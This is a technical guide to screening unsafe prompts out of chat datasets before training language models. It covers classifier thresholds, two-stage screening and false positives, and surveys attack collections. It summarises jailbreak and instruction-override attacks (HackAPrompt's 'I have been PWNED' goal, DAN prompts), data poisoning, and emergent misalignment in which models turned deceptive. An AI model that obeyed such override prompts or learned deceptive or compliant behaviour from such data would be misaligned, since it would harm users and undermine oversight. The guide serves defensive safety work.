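A threshold that works on one collection can fail on another. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services on four sets of texts labelled for hate speech. OpenAI's service had a false positive rate of 5.6% on one set and 41.1% on another. Ovalle and colleagues advise developers to start from the default threshold of 0.5 and adjust it using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

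Lin and colleagues did something similar when they built ToxicChat. They first labelled 720 prompts by hand and agreed on 96% of them. They then looked for a score on Perspective, the older toxicity classifier, below which almost no prompts were toxic, and chose 0.037. Treating every prompt below that score as safe missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts in the trial and saved about 60% of the labelling. In their later comparison of classifiers, Perspective had a recall of only 2.7%, evidently at a much higher threshold.

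The number of unsafe prompts in the sample limits the accuracy of the recall estimate. If 5% of prompts are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 unsafe ones, and a recall of 85% measured on those 50 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. For a false positive rate of 5%, measured on the 950 safe prompts, the margin is only about 1.4 points. Hu found that about 100 items per test were enough to rank models stably, but half of those items were harmful, and ranking models requires less accuracy than setting a threshold.

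Sampling by score yields more unsafe prompts for the same work:

1. Run the classifier on the whole collection and keep the scores.
2. Sort the prompts into score bands and label perhaps 200 from each band, following a written policy.
3. Scale each band's results up to the size of the band.
4. Estimate R, F and the number of prompts lost at each possible threshold.

The lowest band should have a larger sample, because it usually holds most of the collection and one miss there can represent hundreds of prompts.

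A test set made up mostly of unsafe prompts is a poor guide to how a threshold will perform on real prompts. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish classifier whose developers made its threshold for crime more conservative, so that it flagged fewer prompts. On a test in which 97% of the items concerned crime, recall fell by 4 to 15 points and precision rose by only about one, since flagging every item would have given a precision of 97%. The benefit appeared on prompts from real users, where the new version had a false positive rate of about 0.7%. Another Polish classifier flagged 4.7%, although the two models differ in more than their thresholds.

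### First prompt, message or whole conversation

WildChat's developers label a conversation toxic if either of their two classifiers flags any message from the user or the chatbot. The complete dataset has 4,743,336 conversations, according to its description, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*. The open version has 3,199,860, so the rule removed 33%.

This rule is more likely to remove long conversations. Suppose that each message independently has a 2% chance of being flagged. A conversation of m messages then has a 1 − 0.98^m chance of at least one flag. That is 4% for one turn (a question and an answer), 18% for five turns and 55% for twenty. If all of these flags were false alarms, the rule would still delete more than half of the harmless twenty-turn conversations.

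In practice, flags tend to occur in the same conversations, which weakens the effect. In *sharetrawl*, the collection of publicly shared conversations, one screening flagged 2.98% of individual messages. Conversations there average about ten messages, so if flags were independent, about 26% of conversations would contain at least one. A separate screening of whole conversations flagged only 6.15%. The comparison is rough because the two screenings used different models in their first stage, but the gap is large.

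Counting flags on the chatbot's messages can also remove harmless prompts. A user might ask for the plot of a horror film and get an answer that includes a graphic killing. If a classifier flags the answer, WildChat's rule removes the prompt too. A developer who regenerates the answers would have discarded the flagged one anyway.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, searched WildChat for messages that led ChatGPT to flatter users, claim human experiences or encourage dependence. Many were ordinary prompts from small talk or questions about personal development. Moderation classifiers don't cover most of these faults, but the faults they do cover can also appear in answers to ordinary prompts. The researchers judged only the first user message and its reply in this search, but in a second search they found 229 conversations with a clean first reply and a bad one later.

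The best unit of filtering depends on what the developer will train on. Developers who keep only first prompts need to check only those, but those who train on whole conversations should check each message together with the ones before it, because a request like "now do the same for my neighbour" can't be judged alone. Cutting a conversation off just before the first flagged turn keeps the harmless part.

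The complete version of WildChat includes the classifier results for each message, so a developer can apply any of these rules to it. But its owners grant access only to people who explain in detail why they need toxic data. The open version omits the harmless first prompts of conversations in which a later message was flagged.

The stricter rule is justified for some content, such as sexual content involving minors, where losing almost any number of safe prompts is acceptable. WildChat's developers removed all 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's classifier had flagged for this content, even from the complete version of the dataset.

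### Thresholds in published collections

Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns in the first WildChat release at a threshold of 0.1, and 1.69% of messages in *sharetrawl* at a threshold of 0.5. Because the thresholds differ, these rates don't show that WildChat is nearly five times as toxic.

| Collection | Classifier | Flagged when | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | Detoxify | Score above 0.1 | User turns | 8.12% |
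| *sharetrawl* | Detoxify | Toxicity score of 0.5 or more | All messages | 1.69% |
| *sharetrawl* | Llama Guard 3 1B | Unsafe probability of 0.9 or more | All messages | 4.80% |
| *sharetrawl* | OpenAI moderation | The service's own flag | All messages | 2.79% |
| *sharetrawl* | Two language models in sequence | The second model's flag | All messages | 2.98% |
| *sharetrawl* | Two language models in sequence | Score of 50 or more out of 100 | Conversations | 6.15% |

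The units also differ, because the WildChat figure leaves out the chatbot's answers. Coverage of *sharetrawl* was incomplete too. Detoxify had scored about 80% of the messages, and OpenAI's service only 57%, starting with whichever platforms came first in the file. A fair comparison would run one version of Detoxify on the user messages of both collections and apply one threshold. That requires little computing, and developers who store the scores instead of the pass-or-fail results can change the threshold later without rerunning the classifier.

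### Screening in two stages

The conversation labels in *sharetrawl* come from a two-stage method that suits large collections. A cheap model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reads every conversation and passes on those it scores at 5 or more. A stronger and more expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, then gives each of these a score from 0 to 100 and a list of categories. A score of 50 or more counts as a flag. Both models read long conversations in windows of 40,000 characters, and the highest-scoring window determines the result.

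The cheap model ruled out 151,783 of the 243,997 conversations and sent the other 92,214 to the strong model. The strong model flagged 14,998, or 16% of those it read and 6.15% of the total. The first stage was lenient, so the strong model still had to read 38% of the collection.

To check for misses by the cheap model, the maintainers gave the strong model 2,000 of the rejected conversations, and it flagged one. That suggests about 76 misses among all the rejected conversations, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 429. Even at that limit, the first stage lost less than 3% of the conversations that the strong model would have flagged. ToxicChat's check found 1 miss in 48 toxic prompts, which is compatible with a loss of up to about 11%.

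However, the check measures agreement between two models, and nobody labelled the conversations by hand. If Claude Opus 4.8 does not detect some kind of harm, both the flags and the error check will omit it. The model also applies a broad definition of harm. About 84% of the flagged conversations are labelled "misinformation", whereas most flagged turns in WildChat are sexual. Many developers would keep a prompt even if the conversation contained a false claim, particularly if the chatbot made it. They can use the category list to ignore those flags.

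The precision formula shows why a second stage helps so much. In the earlier example, 47% of the 9,000 flagged prompts were unsafe. Suppose a stronger model checks them with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags about 4,040 unsafe prompts and 240 safe ones, so precision rises to 94%, while overall recall falls from 85% to 81%. This assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they often misclassify the same prompts, so the gain will be smaller.

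Huang and colleagues also used a sequence of models, because having a top model judge every WildChat prompt would have cost too much. They passed 1.4 million English prompts through a small Qwen model, then GPT-4o-mini, then Claude Opus 4.6, and ended with 1,047 candidates. They were building a test, so they needed good examples but not every good example. For moderation, the first stage has to be much more lenient, because the prompts it rejects are not checked again.

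### Harmless prompts that filters remove

False positives are concentrated in certain subjects, so other safe prompts can't fully replace them.

Fiction loses the most conversations when WildChat is filtered. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used a language model to find requests for fiction among the 573,453 English conversations in the first release. WildChat's any-message rule had flagged 35% of the fiction conversations and, calculating from the paper's totals, 7% of the rest. Fiction made up 34% of all the conversations but 71% of the flagged ones.

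Many of those flags are correct under a policy that forbids pornography. Gupta and colleagues counted 67,744 flagged fiction conversations and 52,231 sexually explicit ones, so at least 15,513 were flagged without being labelled explicit. But their model identified only 69% of the explicit conversations in a hand-labelled sample, so some of the 15,513 are probably explicit. Filtering also removes less variety than you would expect from the counts, because 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, often by requesting the same story repeatedly.

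Figurative language also causes errors. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard flagged innocent prompts containing words such as "punish" or phrases such as "burn it down". It also flagged prompts with openings typical of jailbreaks, whatever the actual request was. But some of the apparent errors were requests about covert poisoning or planned theft that the test had labelled safe, so the classifier's real false positive rate is lower than its score suggests.

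In medicine, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested four classifiers on 1,100 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless clinical questions.

| Classifier | Harmless questions blocked | Dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 7.4% | 98.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 5.3% | 98.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 3.8% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.2% | 46.0% |

One of the blocked questions was about which drug combinations relieve breathing distress in dying patients. At these rates, if 1% of the medical prompts in a collection were dangerous, only 12% of Llama Guard's flags on them would be correct. The real figure may be higher, because questions about headaches and diets should cause fewer false alarms than questions about sedatives.

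False alarm rates vary across other professional subjects. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a detector, LADE, with several chat models. With five of them, LADE wrongly flagged between 3.1% and 13.7% of harmless health questions, between 0% and 12.1% of security questions and at most 1.2% of legal questions. With another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, its false alarms were also among the most frequent, especially on medical questions.

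Filters may also wrongly remove writing by or about minority groups. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate speech. The services flagged too much harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, too many replies to hate speech, and too many uses of slurs that group members had reclaimed. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. These tests date from 2024 and mostly involved online comments, so the exact rates may not apply to prompts.

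Language models can make the same mistake. In Hu's example, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a person's statement that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing, while Gemma-2-9B did not. Raising the threshold for every prompt would keep some texts like this but miss more real abuse. A developer can instead send flagged prompts on these subjects to a stronger model, and label a few hundred safe prompts from each subject to measure the false positive rate for each subject.

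## Deciding which collections to leave out

A moderation classifier removes prompts one at a time, which works well if most of a collection is harmless. If most of it is unsafe, even a good classifier misses too many unsafe prompts, so it is better to drop the whole collection. Developers should decide this before any filtering, based mainly on the share of prompts that are unsafe.

### Unsafe shares of general collections

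Researchers have used different units to measure the share of unsafe content in a collection. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on the user turns in OpenAssistant, ShareGPT and their own WildChat data. Zheng and colleagues counted the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with at least one flagged message. Lin and colleagues labelled first prompts by hand for ToxicChat.

The *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* counts 4.7 million conversations in the complete version of the later WildChat data. The open version leaves out 1,543,476 of them, or about a third.

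| Collection | Unsafe share | Unit | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | User turns | OpenAI's classifier |
| OpenAssistant | 0.53% | User turns | OpenAI's classifier |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.4% | Conversations with any flagged message | OpenAI's classifier |
| ToxicChat | 7.18% | First prompts | People, after an automatic check |
| WildChat, first release | 10.46% | User turns | OpenAI's classifier or Detoxify |
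| WildChat-4.8M-Full | 32.5% | Conversations with any flagged message | OpenAI's classifier or Detoxify |

Few of these figures are directly comparable. OpenAI's classifier alone flagged 6.05% of user turns in the first WildChat release, 11 times its rate for OpenAssistant and 38 times its rate for ShareGPT. These differences are real and fit how the collections were made. Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant on a moderated site, and ShareGPT's users chose which conversations to share.

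The true shares may be much higher, because OpenAI's classifier missed most of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. Lin and colleagues measured its recall there at 11.7% and its precision at 84.3%, so it flagged only about 1% of the prompts, while people judged 7% to be toxic. ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both draw on the public demo of the Vicuna chatbot, so the 5.4% for LMSYS-Chat-1M is probably a serious underestimate too. Zheng and colleagues also expected more harmful content than they had counted, because the classifier misses some of it.

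The developer's policy can also lower the flagged share. About 62% of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M had a flag for sexual content and 39% had one for harassment, with some overlap. Without the sexual category, the flagged share could be as low as 2% of the dataset.

WildChat's 32.5% looks alarming, and the unit explains only part of it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which used WildChat to train a model that imitates users, reports 837,989 conversations in the open version of the first release. The full first release had about a million, so the same rule flagged roughly 16% to 20% of them. Most of the first release is also in the later one, so the flagged share among the conversations added since must be more than a third.

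One likely cause is that user messages are much longer on average in the later data, and a longer text contains more that a classifier might flag. A few persistent users could also account for much of the increase, as they did for fiction in the first release.

WildChat is still worth keeping. The 32.5% refers to whole conversations, so the share of unsafe first prompts should be lower. The dataset card recommends the open version for most purposes. It still contains unsafe prompts that both classifiers missed, but these should be few enough for a newer classifier to handle.

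If a collection has no published figure for its share of unsafe prompts, reading 100 random prompts is usually enough to decide whether to leave it out. If 50 of them are unsafe, the true share is probably between 40% and 60%. That range is far too wide for setting a threshold, but easily narrow enough to tell a collection like WildChat from one made up of attacks.

### Collections made from attacks

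Some datasets come from people or programs trying to make a model misbehave, and others from researchers building safety tools. The share of unsafe prompts in these datasets is harder to establish because many of the labels describe the chatbot's answers instead of the prompts.

The labels in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two related datasets from Peking University, rate answers, so they don't give the share of prompts that are unsafe. If a dataset had 1,000 requests for help with a crime, each with one answer that refuses and one that complies, half its answers would be labelled unsafe even though every prompt is unsafe. Choi and colleagues used BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF only to test how well classifiers judge answers. They used Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, to test how well classifiers judge both prompts and answers, so a developer can count its unsafe prompts from its labels.

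Anthropic's red-team transcripts are rated by how well each attack worked, which depends on the model's answers. Because the attacks were meant to elicit harmful answers, it is reasonable to treat nearly all of the conversations as unsafe, even though an attack may open with an innocent question.

According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the WildJailbreak dataset has 261,534 synthetic prompts. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests, and language models produced another 82,728 by disguising those requests with tactics taken from real jailbreaks. The remaining prompts are harmless ones written to resemble the harmful ones. This means 50.8% of the prompts are intended to be harmful. Some developers would count fewer, since one example of a harmful request asks the model to diagnose the user's symptoms and say whether they have a psychotic disorder.

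The best-known published jailbreak collection is named after "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a prompt that tells the chatbot to play a character without rules. The study behind it examined 6,387 prompts from four platforms, and *WildTeaming at Scale* used 666 jailbreaks from the collection. If those are all the jailbreaks in the study, they make up about 10% of the prompts, so the unsafe share depends on whether a developer downloads everything or only the jailbreaks. It also depends on whether the developer counts unfilled templates as unsafe, since many jailbreaks have a blank space for the request.

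#### HackAPrompt

A collection can be unsuitable for training even if its content is mostly harmless. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that collected more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people trying to make language models disregard their instructions. In most of the ten challenges, the goal was to make the model print "I have been PWNED". The organisers chose this phrase partly to avoid generating harmful text and partly so that a program could check whether an attack had worked.

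The organisers released the data without cleaning it. They report that some participants entered the same text many times, and others typed random words or characters to test the system. They knew the data contained inappropriate language but had not read all of it, so the share of unsafe prompts is unknown. Elsewhere in the paper, they state that the dataset contains no harmful content that could cause damage. They had not checked this, though it may well be true of most prompts given the goal of the competition.

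A classifier that checks only for harmful subjects would probably pass most of HackAPrompt, but the prompts would still be bad training data for a general assistant. A typical one tells the model to ignore a translation task and print a given phrase, and a model trained on obedient answers could learn to abandon its original instructions whenever a user tells it to. Some contestants also added thousands of tokens of padding so that the model had room for only a short answer. Only 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts from the practice page succeeded.

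### Why filtering does not rescue a mostly unsafe collection

With unsafe share p, recall R and false positive rate F as before, filtering N prompts leaves p(1 − R)N unsafe ones and (1 − p)(1 − F)N safe ones. The unsafe share of the remaining prompts is therefore

p(1 − R) / (p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − F))

The table applies this formula to 10,000 prompts, with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%.

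| Unsafe share before filtering | Prompts left | Unsafe prompts left | Unsafe share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,100 | 75 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 8,700 | 150 | 1.7% |
| 30% | 7,100 | 450 | 6.3% |
| 50% | 5,500 | 750 | 14% |
| 80% | 3,100 | 1,200 | 39% |
| 95% | 1,900 | 1,425 | 75% |

After filtering, a collection that was 10% unsafe keeps most of its prompts and is fairly clean. One that was 80% unsafe loses more than two-thirds of its prompts, and 39% of those left are still unsafe.

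Filtering multiplies the ratio of unsafe to safe prompts by (1 − R) / (1 − F), where R is the classifier's recall on unsafe prompts and F is the share of safe prompts it wrongly removes. This factor is about 0.16 here. If a collection starts with one unsafe prompt for every nine safe ones, it ends with one for every 57. If it starts with four unsafe prompts for every safe one, it ends with about two for every three. To reduce the unsafe share of the second collection from 80% to 1.7%, the level the first one reaches, the classifier would need a recall of 99.6%.

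The damage from adding a mostly unsafe collection is easy to overlook in a large mix. Suppose a developer has 300,000 filtered prompts from a collection that was originally 10% unsafe, and about 5,200 of them are still unsafe. Adding the 3,100 prompts left after filtering a collection that was 80% unsafe makes the mix 1% larger but increases the number of unsafe prompts by 23%.

#### Recall on attacks

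A recall of 85% may be too pessimistic for blunt requests. ExpGuard, the classifier from Choi and colleagues, scores an F1 of 99.2 on HarmBench, a test made up of harmful requests, which implies a recall of about 98%. But even at 98% recall, the collection that was 80% unsafe would be nearly 8% unsafe after filtering.

For disguised requests, 85% recall is often too optimistic. Lin and colleagues labelled the jailbreaks in ToxicChat separately, and OpenAI's classifier caught 10.5% of them. A small model trained on the other half of ToxicChat caught 83.5%, so the right training data helps a great deal. But people who write jailbreaks keep looking for wording that gets past safety systems, and a classifier trained on older jailbreaks may not recognise new ones. If recall fell to 60%, unsafe prompts would make up 63% of what was left of the 80% collection.

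A second classifier with the same error rates would lower the unsafe share from 39% to 9% at best, and would lower it less if it missed the same prompts as the first. The developer would then have about 2,000 of the original 10,000 prompts left.

#### The safe prompts that remain

Those 2,000 prompts would be of little use anyway. The safe prompts in an attack collection are mostly failed attacks, opening pleasantries or contrast cases, which are harmless prompts designed to look harmful. WildJailbreak's contrast cases include a good prompt about avoiding bacteria in raw sushi. But few ordinary users would write anything like another of them, a long request to analyse prejudice against left-handed people in coded language, with an instruction to disregard earlier protocols.

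Contrast cases, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, are useful when a model trains on both kinds, because it can learn to tell them apart. Removing the harmful prompts leaves a large set of odd prompts about sensitive subjects. In WildJailbreak, 78,706 of the 128,756 harmless prompts imitate jailbreaks, so a developer who kept only the harmless prompts would teach the model that jailbreak wording is normal and deserves a helpful answer.

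#### Leaving out part of a collection

A developer can leave out part of a collection and keep the rest. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations with Vicuna-33B make up 3% of the total but at least 13% of the flagged conversations. A developer could drop them and lose little, since nearly 970,000 conversations with other models would remain.

Dropping the Vicuna-33B conversations isn't necessary. With 23% of them flagged, filtering at the error rates above would leave about 4.5% unsafe. Dropping part of a collection makes more sense if more than half of its prompts are unsafe, or if the unsafe prompts come from a few users whom the dataset identifies by a code.

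### What the attack collections are good for

Developers need unsafe prompts to train classifiers, teach models to refuse and test model safety. Attack collections contain many such prompts, which is a strong reason to keep them.

Choi and colleagues measured how much different data sources help a classifier by retraining ExpGuard without some of them. Removing the 27,887 examples from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data and Aegis 2.0 lowered the average F1 on six public prompt tests from 85.7 to 81.3. Removing the 8,859 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and the DAN collection lowered it only to 84.1. The comparison favours the two safety datasets, because they supplied about three times as many examples and one of the six tests comes from Aegis 2.0. Even so, a drop of more than four points is substantial, so a developer training a classifier should include this kind of data.

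The results for refusal training are mixed. *WildTeaming at Scale* fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on general data without refusals, and the model complied with 59.1% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Adding safety data from Anthropic, PKU-SafeRLHF and the DAN collection raised the rate to 66.0%, while adding 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak instead reduced it to 3.1%.

The paper's explanation is that the older datasets were made for comparing two answers, and the better of the two can still be bad. This is plausible, though the paper did not test it by giving the old prompts new answers. The older data did reduce the success rate of the DAN jailbreaks from 66.0% to 27.3%, but the training data included prompts from the same collection.

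Ordinary chat logs also contain attacks, which may be more inventive. *WildTeaming at Scale* used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each prompt, such as adding a disclaimer or presenting the harm as a joke. It found an average of 5.5 tactics per prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.9 in WildChat, compared with 1.8 in Anthropic's data and 2.1 in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Some of this difference comes from how the researchers selected prompts. They kept only flagged prompts from the two chat logs that had made a lightly trained model give a harmful answer, which removed the simplest attempts. A developer who leaves red-team data out of a mix that includes WildChat will probably still have a good variety of attacks.

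None of the seven collections should go in the general part of a training mix, but they differ in what else they can be used for.

| Collection | Unsafe share of prompts | Better use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team transcripts | Nearly all, by design | Training classifiers; refusal training with new answers |
| BeaverTails | Labels describe answers | Training and testing classifiers that judge answers |
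| PKU-SafeRLHF | Labels describe answers | Comparing safer and less safe answers |
| Aegis 2.0 | Can be counted from its prompt labels | Training and testing classifiers |
| HackAPrompt | Unknown; the target phrase is harmless | Detecting attempts to override instructions |
| DAN and similar jailbreak sets | Mostly attacks, some without a specific request | Testing; refusal training |
| WildJailbreak | 50.8% | Refusal training, with its harmless half included |

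Aegis 2.0 is the collection we are least certain about leaving out. If a count of its labels showed that only a quarter of its prompts were unsafe, filtering could reduce that share to 5%. But because it was built to train classifiers, it probably contains many borderline prompts, and it adds little to WildChat for training a general assistant.

WildJailbreak belongs in many training mixes as a separate block of safety data. The developer should choose the size of that block deliberately and not run it through the filter that cleans the chat prompts, because that filter would remove most of the harmful half.

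### Reasons other than safety

ShareGPT has the lowest share of unsafe content of any collection discussed here, but there is still a good reason to leave it out. Its users published their conversations for other people to read, which is far from agreeing to have them copied into a training set. The case for consent is stronger for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The LMSYS site's terms of use are a weak form of consent, since few people read such terms, but they at least mention that conversations might end up in a training set.

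Consent matters most to developers who publish their training data, because they can't take a prompt back if a user objects. Ai2, for example, released permissively licensed training data with its Tülu 3 models (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). WildChat's maintainers accept requests to delete conversations, but this doesn't remove the copies in other people's training mixes.

Leaving out ShareGPT seems to reduce model quality only slightly. Zheng and colleagues compared the better of their two LMSYS-trained models with Vicuna-7B, which was trained on ShareGPT. Vicuna scored 6.17 on MT-Bench and 49.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The LMSYS model scored 6.03 and 47.7 after training on less than a tenth as much text. The true gap may be somewhat larger because, as the researchers acknowledge, LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from both tests.

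ToxicChat is also best left out, although only about 7% of it is toxic. Its licence is non-commercial, and half of it is a test set for moderation classifiers, which becomes less informative if a developer also trains on it. With about 10,000 prompts, it would add almost nothing to LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a hundred times as many conversations from the same service.

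## Deciding what to do with flagged prompts

A developer can delete a flagged prompt, keep it and pair it with a new, safe answer, or set it aside for safety work, such as training classifiers and testing the finished model. Deletion is the simplest option. The right choice depends mainly on the answer that would accompany the prompt in training.

### Why the answer matters more than the prompt

In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads the prompt but usually learns to write only the answer. Training lowers this quantity, summed over the tokens of the answer:

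loss = −Σ log P(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

The model is trained only to predict the answer given the prompt, so an obscene or violent prompt doesn't directly train it to write obscene or violent text. The same flagged prompt can train the model to comply or to refuse, depending on the answer paired with it.

A flagged prompt's effect depends on which answer is labeled "better" in preference training, and on the scorer in reinforcement learning. A scorer that measures only helpfulness will reward compliance with an unsafe request, so a developer without a safety score should keep flagged prompts out of reinforcement learning.

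If every flagged prompt gets a standard refusal, many safe prompts will get one too. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, 5% of them unsafe, a classifier with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 4,250 unsafe prompts and 4,750 safe ones. Suppose also that the model writing the new answers complies with 4% of unsafe prompts and answers the rest safely. The last row of the table assumes that a second classifier, with the same error rates, checks the answers to flagged prompts.

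| Treatment of flagged prompts | Safe prompts with useful answers | Safe prompts with refusals | Unsafe prompts with safe answers | Unsafe prompts with harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 90,250 | 0 | 720 | 30 |
| Refuse all of them | 90,250 | 4,750 | 4,970 | 30 |
| Write new answers and check them | about 94,760 | 0 | about 4,600 | about 56 |

Refusing every flagged prompt is the worst option, because nearly half of the refusals in the data would be to harmless requests. Writing new answers keeps about 4,500 safe prompts and adds nearly 3,900 examples of handling an unsafe request well, but it also adds about 26 more harmful answers. A better answering model or a stricter check would reduce the number of harmful answers. Deletion is still reasonable for a developer who has plenty of prompts and separate safety data.

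Prompts set aside for testing are useful because they show what real users ask for. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, used 120 harmful prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M to measure how preference training had weakened one model's refusals. If a developer also trains on the test prompts, the test will make the model look safer than it is.

### Sexual content involving minors

Developers should always delete prompts flagged as sexual content involving minors, even though some flags will be wrong, such as those on stories where a character's age is unclear. WildChat's developers removed 60,854 conversations for this reason, about 1.3% of everything they had collected.

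Laws on text about child sexual abuse differ between countries. US federal law defines child pornography as visual depictions, which excludes text alone. Text can still be illegal under obscenity law, since the Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that a book without pictures can be obscene. Canada's Criminal Code covers written material that advocates sexual activity with minors, and Australia's covers some material that only describes abuse. Because possessing a file may be legal in one country and a crime in another, developers should get legal advice before setting these prompts aside for safety work.

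The model still has to learn to refuse such requests. To teach it this, a developer can write short requests that name the subject without describing anything.

### What unsafe examples do in fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with almost any harmful request. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakened a model's safety, though much less. Later work has found similar effects in newer models.

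Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, describe a follow-up in which He and colleagues looked for the ordinary examples responsible. They selected 100 harmless-looking examples that changed the model in much the same way as harmful ones would. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on these, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were unusually common among the selected examples.

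Training on harmful answers can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security holes the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, so the same answer can have a different effect after a different prompt. A moderation classifier that checked only the prompts would have flagged nothing in this dataset.

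Harmful examples made up a large share of the training data in these experiments. Ten harmful examples should matter more as a whole training set than among two million examples, so the results probably overstate the danger of a few stray answers. Reddy and colleagues cite research suggesting otherwise, in which the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a model barely grew with dataset size. However, that research studied deliberate attacks, and the harmful answers in a chat log are accidental.

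Training on a fairly clean collection seems to have little effect on harmful outputs. *Concept Influence*, a study of ways to trace behaviour back to training data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on OpenAssistant conversations. The model's score on MT-Bench rose from 38% to 67%, while its harmful outputs increased by about 2%.

### Preference data that rewards compliance

Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, contains unsafe requests for which the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues found this when they examined its roughly 260,000 preference pairs for *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They ran the pairs through a model and used a tool that splits the model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as signs of a refusal. They grouped pairs with similar answers and looked for features more common in preferred answers than in rejected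 ones. These differences predicted the change in the model's behaviour after preference training with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, reports that many of the unsafe requests presented the harm as fiction. A model declined to explain an illegal gun modification for a "thriller novel" before preference training, but tried to help afterward.

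The table shows the average rate of harmful answers on several safety tests. The 70-billion-parameter model used the preference data from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project, and the other three used Dolci.

| Model | Before preference training | After | After, with the worst 5% of pairs removed | After, with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
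| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Bhalla and colleagues scored every answer by how strongly it activated the model's internal signs of refusal, then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored furthest above the preferred one. This lowered average accuracy on the general tests by at most one percentage point. For the two smaller models, they tried several settings and reported the best, so results on new data will probably be somewhat weaker.

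Reward shaping keeps all the pairs and changes the loss instead. Standard preference training of this kind minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x). Δ measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and β is a constant. Reward shaping minimises

−log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ is a negative number. If the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, s⁺ − s⁻ is negative and the added term is positive. The loss is then already low, so the model has less reason to learn compliance. If the preferred answer refuses, the added term is negative and the model learns the refusal more strongly.

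Reward shaping gave the lowest rates of harmful answers, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The four models answered 98% to 100% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks after standard preference training, 93% to 98% after filtering and 80% to 96% after reward shaping. Filtering is probably the better choice for a general assistant, especially since it needs no change to the training software.

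#### Where the pairs came from

Ai2 (2026) has confirmed that Goodfire traced part of the loss of safety to these pairs. Neither organisation names the collections that supplied the prompts in its account. The preference data in *Olmo 3* includes prompts from WildChat and 2,203 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset for teaching models when not to comply. WildChat is a plausible source because it contains so much fiction and role-play, but harmful requests written as stories are also typical of synthetic safety data such as WildJailbreak. The data is public, so anyone could settle the question by matching the prompts in the worst pairs against each collection.

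A possible cause is that Ai2 marks a large model's answer as preferred over a very small model's. This works well for most questions, but if the large model complies with a disguised harmful request and the small one refuses, training on the pair rewards compliance.

Some of the pairs are less worrying. One group involves fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred answers describe this in detail, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. Ai2 surely didn't mean to teach this, but refusing didn't protect anyone either. A developer should read the pairs where only one answer is a refusal and decide which answer better fits the policy.

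#### The same problem in OLMo 2

OLMo 2, the previous generation of Ai2's models, had a similar fault. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a type of harmful request that the 7-billion-parameter version refused before preference training but often complied with afterwards. The researchers averaged the difference in internal activity between the harmful answers and the refusals, and ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely each pair matched that average. They then retrained the model on edited data.

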